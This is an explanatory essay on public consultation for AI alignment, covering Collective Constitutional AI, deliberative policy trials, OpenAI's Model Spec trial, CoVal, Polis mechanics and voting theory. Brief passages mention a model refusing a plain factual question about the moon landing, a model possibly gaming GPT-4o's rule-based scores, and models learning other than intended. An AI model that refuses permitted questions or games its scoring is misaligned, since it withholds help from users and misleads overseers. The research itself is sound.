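The two models performed about equally well on capability tests. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, against 72.4% and 85.2% for the other model. People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, they differed by 22 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. This gap was barely significant and means that one model wins about 53% of comparisons. The paper is inconsistent about which model was less harmful, because it labels the score "harmfulness" in the table and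 "harmlessness" in the text.

The models differed more clearly on bias. The researchers asked them questions without giving enough information to answer, and checked whether they fell back on stereotypes. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, and its improvement was comparatively large on disability. Participants had asked for answers that suit people with disabilities, while Anthropic's constitution had no specific principle on the subject.

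On political opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often refused to give an opinion, in keeping with the participants' wish for impartiality. The same tendency may have helped on the bias test, where the right answer is often that the answer can't be determined.

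The public model gave more information in response to factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Two of the researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences between the models, so these examples don't show how often ordinary users would notice a difference.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the votes. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, but they also differed in style. The public one mostly described good behaviour, while Anthropic's mostly described bad behaviour and repeated some ideas, using the word "harmless" six times. The votes decided which of the 275 statements went into the public constitution, but participants had written most of those statements, and researchers had filtered and edited them. Training a third model on 95 ideas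 drawn at random from the 275 would have shown what the voting added. That model might have behaved much like the public one, because participants agreed on most statements. The median gap between agreement and disagreement was about 75 points, such as 85% for and 10% against.

### A policy that the public could ratify

In 2023, Konya and colleagues tested a process that produced a policy document instead of a trained model. They used it to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each run took two weeks, cost about $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 Americans.

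A run began with a Remesh dialogue in which 200 to 300 people learned about the issue and discussed it. The researchers ranked the replies by predicted agreement in whichever demographic group agreed least with each reply, and picked the highest. GPT-4 turned these into policy clauses and estimated how well the replies justified each clause. The organisers chose which clauses to keep. Experts revised the draft to fix ambiguities and cover unusual cases. A second group from the public criticised it and gave reasons for and against supporting it, and the organisers revised it again. Finally, a larger sample read the policy and voted on it.

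The three policies won 75% to 81% support overall, and at least 70% to 75%, depending on the policy, in every demographic group. GPT-4 compared the clauses with the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found no conflicts, but it judged most pairs of clauses and rights neutral, meaning the two were largely unrelated.

As in the Israeli–Palestinian dialogues, people voted on the final text, including every change that GPT-4, the experts and the organisers had made. But we can't tell from a final vote how much the earlier votes contributed. Americans might have given 75% support to a sensible policy that the experts had written alone, and testing this would require asking the same voters to vote on such a policy.

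Support for a policy also doesn't show that a model can follow it. Somebody has to turn the text into training data or a scoring system, and a clause that 80% of people support can be interpreted in many ways.

### Chain of Alignment

In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), Konya, Ovadya and colleagues argue that asking the public to vote on a chatbot's answers mixes up what people want to happen with what will make it happen. In their example, Alice judges answers to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, but she has no medical training and may choose the answer that makes survival less likely. Two people who want the same outcome can also vote differently because they disagree about which answer will lead to it.

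The remedy is to have the public vote on objectives and experts write the rules for meeting them. The researchers tested this with about 600 Americans and seven mental health experts, using three kinds of mental health prompt: requests for information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations.

GPT-4 drafted objectives from replies that had broad support in a Remesh dialogue, and the experts improved them in a two-hour workshop. Participants in a second public dialogue then voted on the objectives. An objective passed if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic group. Each final set contained five to seven outcomes to bring about, five to seven to avoid, and five to seven values to respect. Overall support for the sets was between 96% and 98%, and support in the least favourable group was between 92% and 96%.

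An earlier mental health policy, made with a process like the one from 2023, had received 76%. Konya and colleagues suspect that separating objectives from rules caused the improvement. They are probably right that people agree more easily about ends than about means, but in this process experts settle the disagreements about means, and the public has no vote on them. For example, nearly everyone wants a chatbot to protect a suicidal user, but whether it should keep the conversation going or insist on a helpline is a harder question.

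The experts and GPT-4 produced 9 to 27 rules for each kind of prompt. Several experts then judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. Its weight for an objective is

share of experts who expect it to help − share who expect it to hurt

If five of seven experts expect a rule to help and one expects it to hurt, the weight is 4/7, or 0.57. The researchers averaged each rule's weights over all the objectives. These averages ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, with a mean of 0.35, so for many combinations of rule and objective the experts were divided or expected no effect.

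To score a response, GPT-4o grades how well it follows each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it). The final score is a weighted average:

score = Σ_r weight(r) · grade(r) / Σ_r weight(r)

If two rules apply, with weights of 0.6 and 0.3, a response that fully follows the first and half breaks the second scores (0.6 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5) / 0.9 = 0.5. A developer could use such scores to train a model, to block bad answers, or to check a model before release.

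Mental health experts also judged 65 responses against the objectives directly. Their judgments correlated with the scores at 0.84. When one response that the experts considered good was compared with one they considered bad, the good one had the higher score about 96% of the time.

This result is promising for 65 responses, but it tests agreement with experts, not with the public. The score measures the public's will only if everyone accepts the experts' view of how to reach the objectives. The study also didn't train a model on the scores, so it has no evidence on how such a model would behave. A model trained to maximise the scores might learn to match GPT-4o's interpretation of the rules without serving the objectives any better.

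### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has connected public votes to the Model Spec, its public document describing how its models should behave, which covers a product with more than a billion users. In February 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people to prepare for broader public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a full trial.

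About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Each read 5 to 20 prompts on which people could reasonably disagree, ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. Three responses represented different opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. This design reduces the similarity that Zhang and colleagues had found among ordinary candidate answers.

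Participants didn't read the Model Spec. To compare it with their rankings, OpenAI gave it to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, which ranked the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of speech, such as political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

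OpenAI points out that GPT-5 had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. GPT-5 might agree with people quite often even without the Spec, so the 80% doesn't measure agreement with the Spec alone. Having GPT-5 rank the responses without the Spec would show how much of the 80% to attribute to the Spec.

OpenAI tried two ways of using the gaps to propose new wording. In the automated one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and wrote proposals. The Ranker then applied the new wording, and OpenAI kept the proposals that brought the Ranker's rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a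 preference the automated method missed. But a researcher couldn't read every response with many more participants.

The proposals then went through internal review. Two secondhand accounts, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), agree on what happened to the most important ones:

| Subject | Participants' view | OpenAI's decision |
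|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | The rules should allow it | Adopted, as a clarification |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Many wanted more of it | Rejected, because of the risk of mass targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share supported it | Deferred until better safeguards exist |

The Spec's old text already allowed "general persuasive political content". The new text allows political content for a broad audience, regardless of the party, politician or campaign it concerns. The votes therefore changed the Spec only where OpenAI already agreed with the participants. OpenAI also reported that it is less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules.

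OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling participants on tailored political content. Participants had ranked the responses to each prompt in isolation, and liking a persuasive letter written for a particular voter doesn't mean approving of sending a million of them. But the participants never had a chance to consider that argument and vote again. OpenAI also didn't ask them whether the final wording matched what they had meant, which it lists among the study's limitations.

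### Asking for reasons as well as rankings

A ranking shows which response a person likes but not why, so whoever writes the rule has to guess the reason. In the same study, OpenAI also asked participants for their criteria. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released these in *CoVal* as a dataset with 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

For each prompt, participants rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. They wanted an answer about whether universal basic income would help the American economy to include arguments on both sides and evidence from real trials. Other criteria contradicted each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include Islamic context.

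The full version of the dataset keeps these conflicts. To score a response, it adds up the weights of all the criteria that the response satisfies, where

weight = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

and then divides by the highest possible total. The fourth root gives widely rated criteria more weight, but only a little. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10. Only the author of an added criterion rated it, so one person who gave their own idea a 10 has the same influence as those 16 people together.

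The core version keeps at most four criteria for each prompt, chosen for high average ratings and compatibility with one another. It is easier to use, but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it favours the dominant views among the participants.

People can also disagree about whether two criteria are compatible. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core criteria, the chatbot should keep a neutral tone and give no personal opinions, but it should also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would agree with both criteria, but a religious parent might well think the second violates the first.

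To test the scores, 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part in the original study, ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. The response with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into one order for each prompt, the full and core scores matched this order for 75% and 76% of the pairs, respectively. The scores evidently predict a crowd's average preferences better than those of any one member. The test was demanding because all the responses to a prompt were versions of the one that people had liked best before.

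Hitzig and colleagues also scored five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. All scored above 50%, which on the core version means satisfying at least about two criteria in four. The "thinking" versions scored higher than the chat versions, and an internal version that complied more often with harmful requests scored lowest. The researchers present the scores as a way to diagnose differences between models, and warn that a higher score isn't always better. They did not use the scores to train a model.

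### Have the votes reached released models?

Votes on statements have shaped language models, but mostly through written rules. Released models learn from paid annotators' choices between pairs of responses, as InstructGPT did, but none of the public trials fed its votes directly into a commercial chatbot.

Anthropic trained the Collective Constitutional AI model for research. According to its model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic then added one principle from that work, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its commercial models. The public consultation therefore had a small effect on a released system, but Anthropic selected very little from the public constitution, which contained 95 ideas.

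At OpenAI, public feedback influences models indirectly, through the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes collective alignment as one of several ways the company gathers this feedback. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Spec, and a group of staff from different departments approves them. OpenAI trains its models towards the Spec, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models. The company acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training lags behind the text and partly because models can learn something other than what their trainers intended.

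A participant's ranking can therefore affect ChatGPT only if someone turns it into a proposal, the reviewers accept the proposal and training succeeds. OpenAI also tests how well its models follow each section of the Spec. These tests can show that a model follows a rule, but not that the votes changed its behavior. Isolating that effect would require comparing a model trained with the rule to one trained without it, as in Anthropic's experiment.

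OpenAI has continued to change the Spec since the 2025 trial. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how models should relate to teenagers and respond to false premises, and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits. OpenAI doesn't mention public votes in the entry as a reason for any of these changes.

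## Whose votes are counted, and who decides what they vote on?

An organiser who wants to consult the public about a chatbot first has to decide who the public is. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) reports on a workshop about public feedback for AI and argues that this choice affects which concerns seem important. One speaker showed polls in which AI experts and users of Anthropic's Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A company that consulted only its own users would hear mostly from people who are positive about AI. It could also miss people who live beside a new data centre but never use a chatbot. National polls have found that new data centres are at least as unpopular as nuclear and coal plants.

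Dai compares several ways of reaching the public. Researchers can study what users type into a chatbot or post about it online, which shows real use but not people's motives or what happened afterwards. They can recruit people for a study or a poll, which gives them control over the questions but takes people out of their everyday context. Or they can accept reports from anyone who wants to send one. This is a good way to discover problems that no researcher thought to ask about, but the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is.

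### Who takes part

For Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues set quotas for age, gender, income and region, but not for race, because the survey company's tools didn't track it. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI by asking respondents whether they had read news articles about it or discussed it with family and friends. Pilots without this filter had produced poor data, even when the researchers tried other ways of explaining the subject.

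Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. Some of the other 42% may have passed the screening anyway, but the filter could still have removed a large part of the population, and people who don't follow AI news may well want different things from AI. For communities with little experience of AI, the researchers recommend more education and more time for deliberation. This would let more people take part, but whoever wrote the educational material would influence how newcomers understood the choices.

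Pay also affects who joins. According to Dai, a typical academic study offers up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states. The people at the workshop weren't sure how this changes the mix of participants.

Most public consultations have no quotas, and the people who vote are those who heard about the consultation and had the time. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations with about 114,000 participants in total. Only about 16% of participants wrote a statement. The most active tenth cast at least 136 votes in their first session, while the least active quarter cast six or fewer. Few people came back for a second session. Polis generally assigns people to opinion groups only if they have cast at least seven votes or have voted on every statement available to them. Up to a quarter of participants may therefore have had no group,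 and their votes can't have affected any group's approval rate.

### Reweighting

Organisers can correct some imbalances by giving more weight to votes from underrepresented groups. Suppose 200 parents vote on whether pupils may use chatbots for homework. Half of all parents are under 40, but 150 of the 200 voters are under 40.

| Parents | Share of population | Share of voters | Approval in population | Approval among voters |
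|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 75% | 70% | 82% |
| 40 and over | 50% | 25% | 40% | 52% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 55% | 74.5% |

The weight for each group is its share of the population divided by its share of the voters. A younger parent's vote therefore counts as 50/75, or 0.67 of a vote, and an older parent's counts as 50/25, or 2 votes. The weighted result is

0.5 × 82% + 0.5 × 52% = 67%

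This is closer to the true figure of 55%, but still 12 points too high, because parents who use chatbots themselves were more likely to vote. They make up half of each age group in the population but four fifths of each age group among the voters. Among younger parents, 90% of chatbot users and 50% of the others approve. Among older parents, 60% of chatbot users and 20% of the others do. Weighting by age doubles the votes of the older parents who took part, but they aren't typical of older parents.

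An organiser who asked about chatbot use could weight by that too, given reliable figures for the whole population. But people who join a consultation can differ from those who don't in unmeasured ways, such as how strongly they feel about the subject. Weighting also can't restore people the organisers excluded. If only chatbot users could vote, the result would be 75% after weighting by age, and there would be no votes from non-users to count more heavily.

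Weighting also reduces precision, because the result depends heavily on the 50 older parents. The 200 weighted votes give about the same precision as 150 unweighted ones.

### A sample of people and a sample of issues

A chatbot has to respond to far more issues than its developers can ask people about, so they need to sample issues as well as people. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) analyses both kinds of sampling together. Each data point is one random person's preference on one random issue, much like a single comparison in preference training. The developer then picks whichever of the chatbot's possible policies agrees with the most data points.

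The danger is that this policy suits the sampled people on the sampled issues and nobody else. For yes-or-no issues, Qiu gives the number of data points that is enough to prevent this:

(c / ε²) · d · (log d + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

With that many votes, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every policy's rate of agreement in the sample is within ε of its rate in the population. The chosen policy is then at most 2ε worse than the best one available. The formula shows how the number of votes needed grows, but a developer can't calculate the number itself because the constant c is unspecified.

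The number d, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the possible policies are. It is the largest number of issues on which the policies include every combination of answers. If a chatbot has a single switch between "cautious" and "permissive" that controls every issue, d is 1. If it has 20 switches, each for a different set of issues, d is 20 and the formula gives more than 20 times as many data points. Qiu compares this to an election in which candidates tailor their messages finely, so voters must watch more debates to learn who really agrees with them.

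The guarantee applies only if the people are a random sample, which volunteers aren't, and if the issues appear as often as their importance warrants, which somebody has to decide. Suppose policy X satisfies 70% of people on everyday questions and 40% on political ones, while policy Y satisfies 60% and 80%. If 90% of the sampled issues are everyday questions, X wins by 67% to 62%. If half are political, Y wins by 70% to 55%, even though the people and their opinions are the same. The public dataset Community Alignment largely avoids politics in its shared prompts, so a developer who used it alone would be choosing something close to the mix that favors X.

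Qiu also extended Arrow's theorem, a famous impossibility result about voting, to samples of this kind. If issues have at least three options and policies can combine them freely, no method can meet all of these conditions for every population:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the method does too.
- The method's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
- With enough votes, the method settles on an order for any two options on which the population isn't evenly split.

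A second version covers policies in which the answer to one issue restricts the answers to others. The impossibility still holds if some issue has three options that a policy can rank in any order without changing its other answers. Borda count, which ordinary preference training resembles, does not satisfy the second condition.

### What organisers control

The wording of a question affects the answers. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently. The polls may also have differed in timing and sample, so wording may not explain the whole 22-point gap.

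On Polis, organisers also supply the first statements. Gelauff found that they wrote a median of 23 before voting began, or about 18% of the final list in the median conversation. A majority agreed with 70% of these statements, compared with 84% of those by participants. For Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. Participants in pilots without seeds had often been confused about what to write. Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds made much difference to the results, since 275 statements remained after moderation.

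Moderation probably matters more. About half of the conversations Gelauff studied used strict moderation, in which nobody sees a new statement until a moderator approves it. Across 112 conversations, moderators rejected about 45% of participants' statements. A few large conversations raise that figure. The median rejection rate was lower, at 14% where participants could vote on nearly everything and 30% in the more open conversations. Polis doesn't tell participants whether a moderator has accepted their statement.

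Some evidence suggests that moderators weren't simply suppressing unpopular opinions. Gelauff looked at 1,212 rejected statements that had received at least ten votes before they were removed. These statements drew more passes than others in the same conversations but not significantly more disagreement, as one would expect if many were confusing or irrelevant. The comparison can't include statements that moderators rejected before anyone voted.

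Strict moderation produces a more complete vote matrix. In conversations with few statements, the median participant voted on 93% of those available, compared with 15% in open conversations. This reduces the need to predict votes, but it also means that the organisers have largely decided what participants vote on.

The platform's developers have influence too, because Polis decides which statement a participant sees next. It gives each statement a weight for the random draw:

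weight = [(1 − p) · (E + 1) · a · (1 + 8 · 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of votes on the statement, a is roughly the share who agreed and p the share who passed. E is the statement's distance from the centre of the opinion map, so statements that separate the groups appear more often. The last factor favours new statements.

The formula strongly favours statements that participants agree with. To avoid extreme values after a few votes, Polis calculates a as (agree votes + 1) / (S + 2). After ten votes, a is 11/12 for a statement that everyone supported and 1/12 for one that everyone opposed. If the two are equally far from the centre, the first is 121 times as likely to appear next. Participants therefore see fewer unpopular statements, but early voters have a great deal of power over what others see. If an organiser sends the link to one campaign group a day before everyone else, that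 group can make a statement rarely appear, even if most later participants would have supported it.

From March 2025 to July 2026, a software bug made Polis give all statements equal priority instead of using this formula. Gelauff suggests comparing conversations from that period with others to measure the formula's effect.

Developers' choices also affect the opinion groups. Polis always looks for between two and five groups, even if a population has no real division. It updates the groups as votes arrive, starting from the previous result each time, so the outcome can depend on the order of the votes. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, the result differed from the reported number in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily right. But a bridging score can change with the groups, so organisers should check whether their winning statements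 still win under a different grouping.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders show how organisers can share some of this power with the participants. Konya and colleagues ran them from April to July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society peacebuilders. At the time, many people doubted that a joint dialogue could work.

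The organisers therefore began with a separate dialogue for each group, involving about 100 people altogether. Israeli Jews went first, because the first group had to take part without any sign of goodwill from the others, and the organisers thought the more powerful side should do that. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza went second. Palestinian citizens of Israel had a third dialogue of their own, because dividing everyone into Israelis and Palestinians might have marginalised them.

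Participants named "red lines" that they wouldn't cross and others that they wouldn't accept the other side crossing. Israeli Jews said they wouldn't talk about deporting Palestinians, and calls for forced displacement were among the things Palestinians objected to most. Israeli Jews also named any justification of the October 7, 2023 attack as a red line. When Israeli and Palestinian facilitators reviewed the results, some worried that this red line would stop people from discussing why the attack happened. They agreed that justifying the attack meant claiming it was morally right, and that explaining its causes was acceptable.

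About 120 people then joined a dialogue in Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic and English. The organisers told participants that Google Translate would translate their statements during the live session and asked them to write simply. Nobody checked these translations before people voted on them, so some votes may reflect translation errors. Native speakers checked the final statements. They had also compared drafts that a language model wrote for the separate dialogues using different prompts. They didn't know which prompt had produced which draft, and they always preferred the drafts made with instructions and examples in their own language.

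The organisers expected unequal numbers from each side but didn't want to turn anyone away, so they used the scoring to give the groups equal influence. One score was max-min agreement, which ignores group size. Participants also ranked the final statements, and the organisers calculated each group's results separately before averaging them. If the groups had 60, 40 and 20 members, a ranking from the smallest group would count three times as much as one from the largest.

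In the final vote, each of the five demands to world leaders won at least 90% agreement from every side, and representatives of the different sides also reviewed the results. The clear favourite was "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages". Five messages to people in the region won at least 84% agreement. Participants ranked a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements second of these five messages, although a rule based only on agreement would have put it last.

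The organisers still decided the dialogue's purpose. They chose the topics based on what the Alliance could use in its advocacy and its members' public communications. They also published only selected results, and no figures for individual sides, to avoid giving anyone material to inflame the conflict.

Konya and colleagues call the project "a case study, not research". They had no time for controlled experiments, so they can't show which parts of the process helped. The participants were peacebuilders who had volunteered and were probably much more willing to agree than most Israelis and Palestinians. The researchers suggest a future project could hold the dialogue online with a varied group, then put the results to representative samples by telephone and in person, including people in rural areas and refugee camps.

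### Careless, dishonest and coordinated votes

Careless voting does less damage than coordinated voting. If 10% of raters vote at random, a statement with 80% support among the other raters gets 77% overall and one with 60% gets 59%, so their order doesn't change. But if a coordinated 10% all support a statement with 60% support among the other raters and oppose a rival with 70%, the first rises to 64% and the second falls to 63%, so the less popular statement wins.

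There is little evidence on how often people cheat or vote carelessly. Gelauff excluded only 2 of 271 Polis conversations because of doubts about the integrity of the votes. However, Polis usually recognises people by a cookie in their browser, so someone who clears the cookie can vote again as a new participant, and someone who does this patiently may leave no obvious trace. The median first session lasted about four minutes and included 28 votes. Participants took about 10% longer over a vote when they disagreed with the majority, which suggests that many of them were reading the statements, though a minority may still have voted carelessly.

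*Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes a defence against fake voters, by Shahaf and colleagues, that requires a supermajority to change the status quo. Suppose 20 of 100 voters are fake. Under simple majority rule, they need only 31 of the 80 genuine voters to pass a proposal. If a proposal needs 61 votes, at least 41 genuine voters, a majority, must support it.

This method can make it hard for genuine voters to change anything. If all 20 fake voters oppose a proposal, 61 of the 80 genuine voters have to support it. If more than a third of the voters are fake and they all oppose a proposal, genuine voters can't reach the threshold even if they all support it. The method also needs a status quo, so it suits a vote on whether to change an existing rule for a chatbot, but not a ranking of a thousand new statements.

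Checking identities would stop fake accounts, but not real people who coordinate. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) simulates this problem for a deliberative poll in which participants write arguments and link them together. Every simulated participant is genuine and votes once, but coalitions of 5% to 25% of participants try to promote their own arguments. Some coalitions attach their arguments to the most popular one on their side, while others flood the discussion with near-identical entries. Merging duplicates, as Huang and colleagues did by hand, removes some of the advantage of flooding.

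Paid raters have an incentive to finish quickly. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, propose a payment scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, meant to make careful and truthful answers worthwhile. They hope to prove that it has the properties they want, but haven't yet.

Rewarding raters for agreeing with each other can discourage them from reporting minority views. In the simplest version, a rater earns money by matching another rater's choice. If 60% of parents prefer answer A, a parent who prefers B would be paid 60% of the time for choosing A but only 40% of the time for answering honestly. A scheme for collecting diverse opinions has to avoid penalizing minority views. Checking whether raters repeat their own answers is safer because it doesn't compare them to the majority.

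### The comparison with current practice

Defenders of public consultation can reply that the usual alternative represents far fewer people. About 40 contractors supplied the preferences behind InstructGPT, and Huang and colleagues say a small group of developers chose Anthropic's standard constitution. A thousand Americans selected by quota are a much broader group, even if the sample excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. They also noticed things the developers had missed, such as the needs of people with disabilities.

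This is a good argument for consulting more people, but it doesn't show that the result represents the public. A small team that writes its own rules is plainly responsible for them. But if the team instead holds a vote for which it chooses the sample, filters the statements and sets the cut-off, it can present the outcome as the people's decision. Huang and colleagues recognise this danger and avoid claiming that their participants expressed the will of the American public.

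They also published the anonymised votes and the code that produced the constitution, so a critic can try a different cut-off or voting rule and see which principles change. Many Polis organisers publish their votes too, which let Gelauff study so many conversations. But the files rarely record when moderators acted or what each participant was shown. Gelauff recommends that platforms log this so outsiders can check how the organisers' decisions affected the vote.

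## Does the result express what the population wants?

Suppose a consultation's raters are a representative sample of the population, the predicted votes match how people would have voted, and 90% approve of a rule for chatbots. A developer could treat that figure as an instruction from the public, as advice, or as one fact among several. The right choice depends on what the votes record.

### A measurement of the public's will

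In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya and colleagues treat votes as a partial record of something real, the will of humanity. Following Thomas Hobbes, they define a person's will as the final judgements about possible futures that determine what the person voluntarily does. The will of humanity is the set of everyone's wills. They represent it as a "will matrix", with a row for every person and a column for every item describing a feature of a possible future, such as a wish or an ethical principle. Each cell holds a number measuring how well the item fits that person's will. A consultation's vote matrix is a tiny part of the will matrix.

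One argument for aligning AI to the will of humanity rests on a single value, that humanity should be able to choose its own future. A powerful system pushes the world towards some futures, so whoever sets its target chooses for everybody. If the target differs from what people would pursue themselves, they lose some of that choice. This argument doesn't require people to be wise or to agree. It also gives researchers a clear task, because if they believe the will of humanity is a real quantity, they can look for errors in how they measure it and reduce them.

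According to Konya and colleagues, a vote measures a person's will only if the voter understands what effect it will have and it really has that effect. They use a small model to show that a platform can meet this condition. In the model, a system adds up everyone's numbers for each of two items and uses the totals to choose between two outputs, each of which would bring about one of the items. Clicking "agree" on the first item adds c to the voter's number for it, which raises the first total by c and leaves the second unchanged. The first output therefore becomes more likely whenever c is above zero. With inferred votes this is only approximately true, because a new vote also changes the votes predicted for other people.

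Much of the data used to train AI fails this test. The contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT were following a company's instructions as part of a job, rather than choosing the future they wanted. The participants in Collective Constitutional AI came closer, but few of them could have foreseen how the researchers would reword their statements as instructions. Konya and colleagues give two examples that pass, the Uber consultation in Taiwan and the UN's dialogues in Libya, where the votes fed into a political process.

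Konya and colleagues also take no position on which rule should turn the matrix into a decision. Reasonable rules produce different winners, so even a complete matrix wouldn't settle what a chatbot should do. People's judgements also sometimes rest on mistakes, as when somebody opposes a tax law that would in fact lower their taxes. One proposed remedy is to give priority to well-informed judgements, and to people's goals over their beliefs about how to achieve them. Someone would then have to judge what voters would think if they were better informed. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind people's errors correspond to anything real, and whether somebody could abuse the power to correct votes by removing inconvenient ones.

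Aviv Ovadya, a co-author of *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, added a statement of his own. He worries that the phrase "the will of humanity" could suggest that humanity is a monolith with coherent goals, and that calling this will a "signal" could suggest that a poll is enough to detect it.

### A compass, not a decision

Revel and Pénigaud argue that no collective will exists to be measured apart from the procedures that represent it. Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes. People also express different preferences in different settings. For example, a secret ballot protects voters from pressure, while a public one makes them answerable to others, and neither result is more genuine than the other. Political philosophers also have not agreed on what a general will would be, even in principle.

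Revel and Pénigaud still think consultations are useful. A good one responds to real changes in opinion, so its result isn't arbitrary. They compare it to a compass, which helps a group find its way without prescribing the route. They propose two criteria for judging a consultation. Under the mirror criterion, people should be able to recognise themselves in the result. Under the reflective criterion, they should have considered their own wishes alongside other people's conflicting values. Revel and Pénigaud classify opinion polls, Polis, Remesh and Community Notes as aiming only at the first. They classify the Habermas Machine as aiming at both, because participants criticise a draft before the system revises it.

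The methods also depend on assumptions that organisers rarely state. The microcosm hypothesis is that a small representative sample can stand for the whole population. The bridging hypothesis, familiar from Polis, is that support from dissimilar people makes a statement representative. Revel and Pénigaud give a counterexample to this with 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats. All the Republicans agree on one set of issues and all the Democrats on another, but one Republican and one Democrat also share an opinion that nobody else holds. That opinion has 1% support in each party, while every party-line statement has 100% in one and 0% in the other. Max-min agreement therefore ranks the shared opinion first, although only two of the 200 people support it. Requiring a minimum level of overall support would prevent this.

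Revel and Pénigaud also doubt the will matrix because each cell records how much a person likes a statement but not why. Suppose two parents vote against banning phones in school, one because she thinks the ban is unenforceable and the other because she thinks children have a right to their phones. The matrix records the same vote for both, but only the first parent would change hers if the school bought secure phone lockers. Revel and Pénigaud would like a language model to interview people, confront them with opposing arguments, and summarise where they agree and differ, perhaps without any matrix. They concede that the result would be harder to inspect.

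They give several reasons for not letting such results bind anyone. People can consent only to rules they understand. Everybody can see how "one person, one vote" works, but hardly anyone could check how a model turned thousands of comments into a conclusion. Citizens also can't hold a language model responsible for a bad decision, as they can an official. And a leader who claims to know exactly what the people want can dismiss opponents as mistaken about their own will.

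These are good objections to binding decisions based on inferred votes or AI summaries. They are weaker against a final ballot on a finished text, like the one in the Israeli–Palestinian dialogues, because anyone can understand a count of real votes. The compass view also leaves open who decides how a chatbot should behave, and someone has to. When OpenAI rejected its participants' wish for more tailored political content, it used the votes as a compass and made the decision itself. Revel and Pénigaud rely on public institutions that must justify their decisions to citizens, but a private company has no such duty to the users of its chatbot.

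### A fair procedure without a true answer

A vote might settle which principles AI should follow even if it doesn't measure anything. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) starts from the fact that reasonable people hold conflicting moral beliefs. Even someone who had discovered the true morality couldn't persuade everybody of it, so building it into AI would mean imposing it on the rest. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles. Voting treats people as equals and lets more of them live under rules they have endorsed. It can also give a decision legitimacy that a good argument alone would not, because people have actually accepted the principles.

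Gabriel is sceptical of systems that continuously add up preferences, because preferences are often inconsistent and maximising preference satisfaction ignores who benefits. He is more hopeful about people discussing and voting on an AI system's basic principles while leaving the details to others. By this standard, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons has a weaker claim to legitimacy than a constitution chosen by vote, because its raters never see the principles that their choices add up to.

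People can agree on a principle without agreeing on what it means. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that the documents converged on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but interpreted those principles in substantially different ways. If 95% of people approve of "AI should be fair", some may mean that AI should follow unbiased procedures, and others that its benefits should reach everyone.

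Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose their voting rules deliberately. They expect a wider consultation to produce a fairer system that more people accept. But somebody has to pick one of several fair rules, and a vote on the choice would need a rule too. One practical answer is to announce the rule before anybody votes, so that the organisers can't choose whichever one gives the result they like. Another defensible rule might still have produced a different result, but people who lose the vote would have less reason to think they were cheated.

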